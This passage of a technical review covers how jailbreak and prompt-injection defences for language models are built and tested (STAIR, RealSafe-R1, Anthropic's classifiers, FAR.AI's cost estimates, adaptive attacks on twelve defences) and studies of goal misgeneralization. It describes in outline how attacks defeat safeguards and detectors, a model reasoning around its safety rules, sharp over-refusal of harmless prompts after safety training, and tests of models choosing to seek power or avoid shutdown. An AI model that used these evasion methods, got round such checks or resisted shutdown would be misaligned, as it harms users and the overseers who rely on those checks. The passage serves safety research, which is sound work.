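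The researchers first had GPT-4o write almost 20,000 example answers divided into reasoning steps, and used them to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B. In the second stage, each model generated its own training data by tree search. The program samples four possible next steps of reasoning from a prompt, follows some of them to a final answer, scores the answer and passes the score back to the steps that led to it. After up to 200 rounds, high-scoring steps become examples to prefer and low-scoring steps become examples to avoid. The researchers repeated this stage three times.

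The score has to prevent the search from rewarding a very helpful set of instructions for a crime. The model rates its own answer for helpfulness, *H*, and safety, *S*, each between −1 and 1, and the reward is

$$R = S\cdot H + 2S$$

A safe and helpful answer scores 3, and a safe but unhelpful refusal scores 1. An unsafe answer scores −1 if it is useless and −3 if it is very helpful. Safe answers therefore always score higher than unsafe ones, and helpfulness lowers the score of an unsafe answer.

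In the last stage, the researchers trained a separate reward model on the same search trees. It scores partial answers as the main model writes them, so the system can follow several lines of reasoning and keep the most promising.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, which they disguised with two published jailbreak methods, PAIR and PAP. A score of 1 means the model gave no harmful help. Llama's average rose from 0.41 to 0.88, while the best competing training method reached 0.73. Qwen's rose from 0.38 to 0.85. With the reward model guiding its answers, Llama reached 0.94, about the same as Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5. It also became more useful in general, winning 38.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a test of everyday requests, up from 25.6%.

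The model's accuracy also rose from 58.3% to 69.2% on AdvGLUE, a test of language tasks with adversarially altered wording. AdvGLUE measures a more traditional kind of robustness, and the model improved on it through reasoning, without adversarial training.

STAIR searches extensively for the best reasoning about a given prompt, whereas adversarial training searches for the prompt that a given model handles worst. STAIR included 1,000 jailbreak prompts in the second round and 2,000 in the third, but they came from an existing collection. The method does not use the min-max formula.

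### RealSafe-R1

RealSafe-R1, described earlier, is the simpler of the two methods. It reuses STAIR's sources of harmful prompts but not its tree search or reward. Tsinghua University's page on Dong says that an alignment method presented at the ICML 2025 conference, apparently STAIR, was "applied to the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1". If this refers to RealSafe-R1, "applied" overstates how much of STAIR was used.

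The team learned from its earlier work on STAIR. The STAIR paper tried to reproduce deliberative alignment on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on undisguised harmful requests rose from 0.56 to 0.98, but it scored only 0.58 under PAIR. When the team gave the full DeepSeek-R1 written safety policies for the later RealSafe-R1 project, the model sometimes reasoned its way around the stricter rules by assigning a dangerous request to a more permissive category, so the team used a plain instruction to refuse instead. The 8-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 scored 0.75 under PAIR on the same scale.

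For RealSafe-R1, Zhang and colleagues report scores on the opposite scale, where 0 means no harmful help. The table compares five DeepSeek models before and after the training. The last two columns come from XSTest, whose safe prompts are harmless questions that sound alarming.

| Parameters | Harm under PAIR, before | Harm under PAIR, after | Harmless questions fully answered, before | Harmless questions fully answered, after |
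|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.48 | 0.02 | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| 7 billion | 0.61 | 0.11 | 90.0% | 9.6% |
| 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.25 | 90.8% | 56.8% |
| 14 billion | 0.72 | 0.15 | 94.0% | 74.8% |
| 32 billion | 0.73 | 0.27 | 94.0% | 79.2% |

The paper calls the increase in refusals of safe prompts "slight". That is hard to accept for the 7-billion-parameter model, which went from answering nine in ten of these prompts to one in ten. One of the models refused to say how best to execute a risky plan. A model that refuses nearly every prompt that sounds alarming will look very safe on a jailbreak test, so the 7-billion-parameter model's harm score of 0.11 is weak evidence that it recognizes attacks.

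The result for the 32-billion-parameter model is more convincing. Its harm score under PAP fell from 0.61 to 0.10, while it still answered most of the harmless questions and its average on mathematics, science, coding and truthfulness tests stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the refusals come from a lack of harmless requests in the training data, and they plan to add some. The STAIR paper used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so it has no comparable figure for harmless questions.

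Neither paper reports an adaptive attack. PAIR and PAP were already public, and nobody redesigned them to exploit a model that reasons about risk before answering. Both papers print the same jailbreak prompt, word for word, although they concern different models. This suggests that the team used a fixed set of disguised requests instead of searching for new ones against each model, which would have made the tests even easier to pass. Each result also covers only one attack strength, whereas Dong and his co-authors asked in 2019 for a curve across a range of strengths.

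Surprisingly, a team with this background didn't attack its own defences harder. Dong's page also lists a robust image classifier based on diffusion models among his main works on defence, but neither language-model paper uses it. The skills the group is known for may have influenced its choice of problem, but they are hard to find in its methods or tests.

### Classifiers around the model

The defences discussed so far change the model itself, but Anthropic also puts separate classifiers around its models. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of what is and isn't allowed, and used it to generate large amounts of artificial training data for the classifiers. When a new threat appeared, it could change the list and generate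 more data.

These classifiers are harder to attack than image classifiers, although both label inputs and so might seem equally vulnerable to adversarial examples. The prompt has to get past the classifiers and also make the main model produce a useful answer, and the GPQA results show that disguising the prompt may ruin the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues attacked this system and found that it had trouble when the prompt or the answer looked harmless in isolation. They replaced its two classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the prompt. People paid to break the old system had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one in 53,000. Against the new one, they found 2 in 226,000, or one in 113,000. Four attacks on the old system got reasonably detailed answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack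 did so on the new system, and it took 100 hours to find.

Two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the rate with much confidence. At the old system's rate, attackers would find about four in 226,000 queries on average, and would find two or fewer about one time in five by chance. An improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers had a lightweight classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to a more accurate classifier. The lightweight classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anybody. In 569,000 queries to this system, attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities, but none got it to answer all eight questions at a level close to an unprotected model's. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme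 found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which uses activations that the main model has computed anyway:

$$p_t=\sigma\big(w^{\top}\psi_t+b\big)$$

Here ψ<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the activations at word *t*, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the researchers average the score over several consecutive words, so that one odd word can't cause a whole conversation to be classified as harmful. A second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

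This system uses one-fortieth of the compute of the single large classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. After 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody had found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. The testers work at Anthropic and built the defence, but they paid others to break it and reported that experts had broken an intermediate version. This makes their evidence considerably stronger than the Tsinghua group's.

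### What a jailbreak cost in July 2026

FAR.AI tested four leading models from outside. It split known jailbreaks into their components, recombined these automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
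| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

FAR.AI says that these figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some of the models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. A cost of $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a government. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks and doesn't regard the two best results as proof of safety.

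FAR.AI attributes the more than hundredfold difference between products of the same generation to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. These include refusal training, filters on prompts and answers, and monitors that check a model's reasoning before it replies. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist, and that closing the gap requires no scientific breakthrough. Because it attacked whole systems, we can't determine from its prices how much each layer contributed.

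Bengio and colleagues gave a similar account of the field in February 2026. They reported that the success rate of attacks had been falling but was still relatively high. They rated content filters as very effective against misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks, and said that preventing certain harms may require several layers of defence.

Layering jailbreak defences helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But an attacker who searches for a prompt that defeats all three is looking for the cases where they fail together. This has long been known in adversarial robustness, and it applies to any kind of layer.

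Monitoring gives chatbot companies a defence that image researchers rarely considered. An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can try any number of pictures unnoticed, but someone attacking a commercial chatbot has to send every failed attempt to the company, which can close the account. If finding a serious weakness takes 100,000 queries about nerve agents, the attacker may well lose access first. A defence with a high worst-case loss can therefore still work if the company catches attackers before they find the worst case.

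Most of the visible progress seems to come from classifiers, monitoring and money. Adversarial training contributes to the refusal layer, but none of these sources credits it with the difference between the strong and the weak models. Robustness research can claim more credit for how people test the defences. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2019 work by Carlini and colleagues for the point that attackers usually find a way around a defence that used to hold, and they improved their own system by paying people to break it. Robustness research deserves only part of the credit for this approach, because computer security researchers were testing defences this way long before anyone attacked an image classifier.

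The Tsinghua group also chose a harder setting than Anthropic did by releasing RealSafe-R1 as open weights, which anyone can download and run. A company can put filters and monitors around a model on its own servers, but someone who downloads the model can leave them out, retrain it until it stops refusing, or use the original DeepSeek-R1 instead. Bengio and colleagues see fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard open-weight models. With such models, attackers can leave out most of the layers behind the best results of 2026, so the defence depends mainly on what training can build into the weights.

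## Worst-case evaluation

Anthropic paid people to spend 1,700 hours attacking the final version of its jailbreak defence. RealSafe-R1 was tested against two published attack methods that nobody had adapted to it. A robustness researcher would trust the first result much more, whatever the scores, because many image defences have passed their developers' tests and then failed as soon as somebody else attacked them.

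### Defences that failed when outsiders attacked them

One of these defences came from the Tsinghua group. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tried to clean an altered picture before it reached the classifier. Ordinary cleaning leaves a little of the attacker's noise behind, and the classifier amplifies it layer by layer. They therefore trained their program so that the classifier would respond to the cleaned picture as it did to the original. The method won the defence competition at NIPS by a large margin, and they reported that it helped even against white-box attackers. A few months later, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) reported that neither this defence nor another from the same conference was robust. The competition result had shown only that the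 method did better than its rivals against the attacks in the contest.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found a common reason for such failures. The usual attack on a picture follows the gradient, and many defences made the gradient useless without making the classifier any harder to fool. One defence turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that a tiny change to the pixel usually changed nothing and occasionally flipped a digit. Others added randomness, or put the picture through so many steps of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

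An attacker who knows about the obstacle can get around it. When a step had no usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the defence normally to get its output, then used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. When a step was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were said to resist white-box attacks but had no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the other two were forms of adversarial training. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits set in each paper. One team had dismissed a stronger attack on its randomized defence as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The defence that rewrote pixels as ones and zeros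 had a reported accuracy of 80% when combined with adversarial training. The new attacks reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. The share of defences that their developers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke them all using existing techniques. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

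Three of the thirteen defences have a first author named Pang, apparently the Tianyu Pang who worked on the Tsinghua denoiser. One of them gives each label a fixed point in an abstract space, places the picture in the same space and chooses the label whose point is nearest. Its developers had tested it only with standard attacks, which try to raise the usual training loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead moved the picture straight towards a wrong label's point, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%. Another of the three defences was tested against many attacks, including the Tsinghua group's momentum attack. But three of those attacks were so similar that if one failed the others probably would too, and each ran for only ten steps.

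In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated the failure of a defence that had appeared at a top computer security conference. Its classifier normally labelled 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but when he ran the developers' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tested. An attack should make a classifier less accurate, so the developers could have seen without any special skill that something was wrong with theirs. Carlini changed one character, so that the attack lowered the loss instead of raising it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

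### What the field now asks of a test

Researchers insist on a threat model, adaptive attacks and outside testers because of these failures. A threat model applies to the attacker as well as the defender. If researchers claim that a defence resists changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, someone who fools it with a change of 0.1 has learned something useful but hasn't refuted the claim.

Carlini and colleagues also ask defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. A defender may keep a small secret, as a bank customer keeps a PIN, but only if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

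The advice to test with adaptive attacks is hard to turn into a procedure. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a useless gradient. For example, a one-step attack might work better than one that takes many steps, or random changes might find failures that the gradient attack misses. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list isn't a conclusive test. Tramèr and colleagues think that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. If they are right, much of what the field learned about testing is a skill that particular people have, and newcomers can't acquire it from a checklist.

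### Twelve defences for language models

Some of the same people later attacked twelve defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Some of these defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as an email. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

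| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tried for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

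MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of attacks from a fixed set. The 100% success rate against circuit breakers is especially discouraging, because they were meant to work whatever the prompt. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the code. This illustrates the rule about secrets, since keeping the design secret helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

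Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search over prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because a case counted as a human success if any participant succeeded. Still, this is the reverse of the result for images, where a simple program beats any person.

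Gradient attacks are much weaker on text than on images. The method that Carlini helped to publish in 2023 needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a language model's defences has more in common with computer security than with research on adversarial examples. Researchers who test these defences have kept the older field's distrust of untested claims, even though its best algorithm did not transfer well.

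The image standard disregards how long an attack takes and how much it costs, and that may need to change. Athalye and colleagues argued that an image classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise allowed the attacker a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost. This is sensible for a model with open weights, which an attacker can probe indefinitely. But a company that can close accounts benefits when attacks get slower. If a defence raised the price of a jailbreak from $50 to $5,000, FAR.AI's estimates would show a large improvement, while Nasr and colleagues' measure would still show a 100% attack success rate.

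The success rates also can't be used to rank the defences, since each faced different tasks and a different attack, but they show that the original figures were poor guides to what a determined attacker could achieve. The jailbreak scores of STAIR and RealSafe-R1 have not yet been tested against such an attacker. The Tsinghua group had already seen adaptive attacks defeat its award-winning denoiser, so it had more reason than most to test STAIR and RealSafe-R1 against them.

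### What ten thousand clean tests can show

Random tests easily miss rare failures, as the one-in-a-billion example showed, but a clean result still tells a developer something. The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose that a model fails once in a million uses, and that its developer tries 10,000 random inputs. The probability of seeing no failure at all is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.99$$

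The test will therefore find no failures about 99% of the time. If people then use the model 100 million times, they can expect about 100 failures.

The developer doesn't know the true rate and has to reason from the clean result. The usual way is to ask how high the failure rate *p* could be before 10,000 clean tests became too lucky to believe, with "too lucky" meaning a probability below 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

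If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. That result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the bound would hold only if the test inputs resembled the inputs people send in use.

A targeted search instead gives the developer an instance of a failure. Say a tester spends an afternoon looking for a message that makes a bank's chatbot reveal another customer's balance, and finds one. The bank now knows the flaw exists, and it can read the message, work out what went wrong and check whether a repair works. But it can't tell from the message how often customers will send something like it, because the tester chose it only for its effect. The bank can't work out a rate from the length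 of the search either, since a better tester might have needed ten minutes.

Whether the lack of a failure rate matters depends on whether someone would cause the failure deliberately. A thief who learns of the message can send it a thousand times, so how often honest customers send it is irrelevant. If the bank is worried only about accidental failures, that frequency is most of what it needs to know. Alignment researchers face both situations, so they need examples to show that a model can misbehave and rates to decide whether it will do so often enough to matter.

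### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the risk from rare failures without waiting for one to happen. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. For each test query, Jones and colleagues measure the probability *p* that it produces the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. This is far more informative than one answer per query, because two queries may both get refusals even though one is much more likely to produce the behaviour.

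They then look at how the riskiest queries get worse as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. If ψ<sub>*n*</sub> is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n* the scores should lie close to a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

The form of the line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of queries they expect in deployment.

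As a made-up example, suppose the riskiest query in a hundred produces the behaviour once in 100 million attempts, and the riskiest in a thousand does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the straight line holds, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the riskiest query in 10,000 would produce the behaviour once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in ten. The tester could predict these failures despite having seen none in a thousand ordinary tests.

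Risk can also build up over many queries, even if no single query is bad. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used small samples to forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in a much larger set, then compared the forecast with the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, 72% did. An underestimate would falsely reassure the developer, and the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

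They mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The second set of experiments is closer to alignment, because no user was trying to cause harm. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant with a certain personality. They then gave the same model these instructions and multiple-choice questions that tested whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their method's average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05, against 0.12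 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the test sample had made the bad answer the likelier one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The method did much better at forecasting how many sets of instructions would lead the model to make the bad choice. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about ten, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

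These results are promising, but they depend on the assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same source. That assumption breaks when attackers change their queries after one approach fails, when customers find new uses for a model, or when a model recognizes tests. The largest sets in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the samples, while a real service may handle billions of queries. Multiple-choice answers may also be weak evidence of what a model would do when it can act.

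Jones and colleagues build partly on earlier methods for estimating rare failures in image classifiers and self-driving cars, so some of this expertise comes from the older field, though from its statistics rather than its attacks. They regard searching for failures as a separate approach with its own weaknesses, since a search can find cases too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kind of input. A developer who used both estimation and search would be more likely to notice when one was misleading.

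### When nobody agrees what counts as a failure

All of this assumes that somebody can recognize a failure. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn and colleagues doubt that researchers can do so reliably enough to measure progress. They cite studies in which language models used as judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Benchmarks also mix different kinds of harm into one score. Some, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse this. Such a model would look easy to attack even when it behaved as its developer intended.

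*Position* adds that a judge can favour certain defences. If a developer filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the defence may score almost perfectly without being effective. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different system.

Even a basic check from image research doesn't work for language models. An attacker who can change a picture without limit should defeat every classifier, since they can replace a panda with a gibbon. A defence that survives this test has probably just disrupted the attack. Attackers can already type anything into a language model, yet automatic attacks often fail even against undefended models. So when an attack fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

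The objection is much stronger against claims of safety than against claims that a defence is broken. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, and a reader doesn't need a formal definition of harm to see that a defence has let through something it was meant to stop. The objection also matters less when the failure is an action. A program can check whether an assistant sent an email it shouldn't have sent, so many prompt injection results are easier to trust than jailbreak results. It can also check whether an agent deleted a file or disabled a monitor. The objection is strongest when the failure is something like subtly bad advice, which two experts might judge differently.

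Schwinn and colleagues propose studying simpler versions of the problem. A researcher could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to reveal a key only when someone types a hidden phrase, then challenge people to extract the key. Everyone would know that a successful input exists, so failing to find one would show a weakness in the search. The same design could test auditors of a model's aims. A developer would plant an unwanted aim in a model, and auditors who didn't know what it was would try to find it. The result would measure the auditors' skill, though a planted aim may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident in training.

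Besides recommending small formal problems, *Position* asks each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration that a popular chatbot gives dangerous help can be valuable even if nobody can define "dangerous" precisely. The paper also calls for researchers to work on open models, companies to keep fixed versions available for research, and the community to run shared leaderboards.

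Simple problems may leave out the weaknesses that matter, as Schwinn and colleagues concede. They mention that people could jailbreak most leading models by putting a request in the past tense, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed. They also predicted that outsiders would rarely break language-model defences as they had broken image defences, because the work would be too expensive. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve such defences later the same year, but their team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran a large competition. The prediction was wrong about whether these defences would be broken, but it may still be right about most university laboratories.

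### ARES, MultiTrust and adaptive testing

The Tsinghua group's benchmarks come from the side of the field that values comparison between models. ARES runs the same set of attacks against every image classifier, and MultiTrust gives every multimodal model the same prepared tasks. MultiTrust is the more rigid of the two, because ARES's white-box tests use a fixed method to compute new images tailored to each classifier.

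Anyone can repeat a fixed test with little effort, use it to compare fifty models fairly, and check whether a new version has become worse. Adaptive attacks lack these advantages because an expert designs each one for a single defence, and two experts may get different results.

However, a fixed test gives much better evidence when a model fails than when it passes. A model that gives dangerous advice on a MultiTrust question has a problem, but if it passes every question, it may be safe or its developer may have trained it on similar questions. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with almost perfect scores on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. The shared leaderboards that Schwinn and colleagues recommend would have the same weakness unless someone also attacked the leading entries individually. A developer could sensibly run a benchmark like MultiTrust on every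 new version and save the expensive human attackers for the versions it intends to release.

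## Adversarial training and goal misgeneralization

Adversarial training is meant to remove the failures that worst-case evaluation finds. It is less clear that it can repair a wrong goal, which may affect a model's behavior only in situations the developers never tried.

### A wrong goal or a missing ability

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes an agent that runs past the moved coin in the coin game, CoinRun, from one that loses its ability and dies or gets stuck. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent causes.

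Under the paper's definition, an agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment while its movements fit the pursuit of some goal better than they fit a fixed routine. The researchers tested this definition in a small grid world. They calculated a probability above 99.9% that an agent was goal-directed when it reliably walked to its target's former location. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorized a route and got lost when it started from another square. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to guess the agent's goal and test the guess.

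In one test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. It ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there, so the part of the system that chooses moves had apparently learned to go right. The part that estimates future reward had learned something else. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Correcting this agent's goal would therefore mean correcting two different mistakes.

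*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. Adding more training levels of the same kind can't settle which goal the agent learns, but adding levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour can. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random on just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere.

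In both cases, the researchers already knew that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level. A developer who doesn't know what the agent might confuse needs a way to find levels that expose the confusion.

### Searching for regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, leave that search to a program. It looks for levels on which the agent does much worse than it could have done. This shortfall is called regret:

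$$G(\pi,\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\ell)-V(\pi,\ell)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, ℓ is a level, and *V* is the reward the policy can expect on that level under the intended goal, with later rewards counting for less. The "max" is the best that any policy could do there. Ordinary training tries to make the average of *V* over the training levels as high as possible. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest:

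$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\ell}\ G(\pi,\ell)$$

This has the same shape as the min-max formula for images, with a whole level in place of a change to a picture.

A hypothetical example shows why training with a regret-seeking adversary might help. Suppose that the coin is not at the end on one CoinRun level in 10,000, and that the agent gets 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. An agent that always finds the coin averages 1, while one that always runs to the end and misses the coin on the unusual level averages 0.9999. If training stops anywhere within 0.001 of the best score, it could produce either agent. But the second agent's regret is 1, the highest possible, on the unusual level and 0 on every other level, so a regret-seeking adversary will select the unusual level once it finds it. If half of the training levels then resemble that one, the second agent's average drops to 0.5, and training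 pushes strongly against running to the end.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, and let ε be how far below the best possible score training may stop, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that counts as good enough in training and still pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. The training objective doesn't rule out this policy, though the theorem doesn't show that training will find it. With minimax regret, every policy within ε of the optimum also comes within ε of the best possible score after deployment, on any mixture of levels.

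The second result holds because the agent can see which level it is on, so some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on its worst level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of levels. This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. Carlini's argument about attackers and chance uses the same inequality and has the same condition.

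### Three mazes

The experiments use a simulated mouse in mazes on a 13 × 13 grid. In each experiment, a proxy goal agrees with the intended goal on ordinary levels. The last column gives the approximate share of levels on which the two goals had to differ for the mouse to learn the intended goal under ordinary training.

| Intended goal | Proxy | Ordinary level | Separating level | Share needed |
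|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed mixture. The researchers compared it with two methods that favor levels with high regret. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the same mixture, stores those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the variants with high regret. In the main experiments these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. Neither method follows a gradient to find the worst level, so the Tsinghua group's momentum attack,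 which relies on gradients, would not apply here.

Computing regret requires knowing the best possible score on each level. The researchers tried both an exact figure, found by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, and an estimate, the highest score the agent had achieved on that level. The estimate is closer to what a developer would have in practice.

In the corner maze, every regret method still worked when only 1% of levels were separating. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

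The agents that failed remained capable. In the two cheese mazes, agents trained with each method did well on ordinary levels, and on separating levels the failing ones went competently to the corner or the dish. Successful training therefore changed what the mouse pursued, as correcting a wrong goal should.

Less advanced versions of the search stopped working once separating levels became rare enough. The worst result was in the maze with keys and chests, where ACCEL with the rough estimate did worse than domain randomization. When there are few chests, the agent seldom gets a high score by luck, so its best recorded score was too low, which made its regret look small on levels where it was large. ACCEL's freedom to edit levels then made this error worse. In the corner maze, the researchers also kept the walls fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions. Some trained agents had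 blind spots, positions where they still didn't go to the cheese.

When the original mixture contained no separating levels, the only method that succeeded was a version of ACCEL whose edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese anywhere in the maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a closer copy of the image method, in which the adversary looks for the lowest reward. The stored levels soon consisted of levels where the agent scored zero, and the agents did poorly even on ordinary levels. An adversary can always force a score of zero by walling off the cheese. Image researchers don't have this problem, because a slightly altered picture of a panda still has a correct label that the classifier could give. Regret avoids the problem because it measures the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's reward, which is zero on an impossible level. The structure of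 adversarial training carried over to this problem only after researchers changed what the adversary searches for.

### Situations nobody can generate or judge

The theory assumes that the adversary can produce the separating situations and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions hold in the mazes because the researchers wrote a program that can put the cheese anywhere and always rewards reaching it, but they are hard to meet in other settings.

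Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase in the way. Nothing in the robot's training determines whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. An adversary could add vases to the training situations, but a person would still have to specify what a vase is worth.

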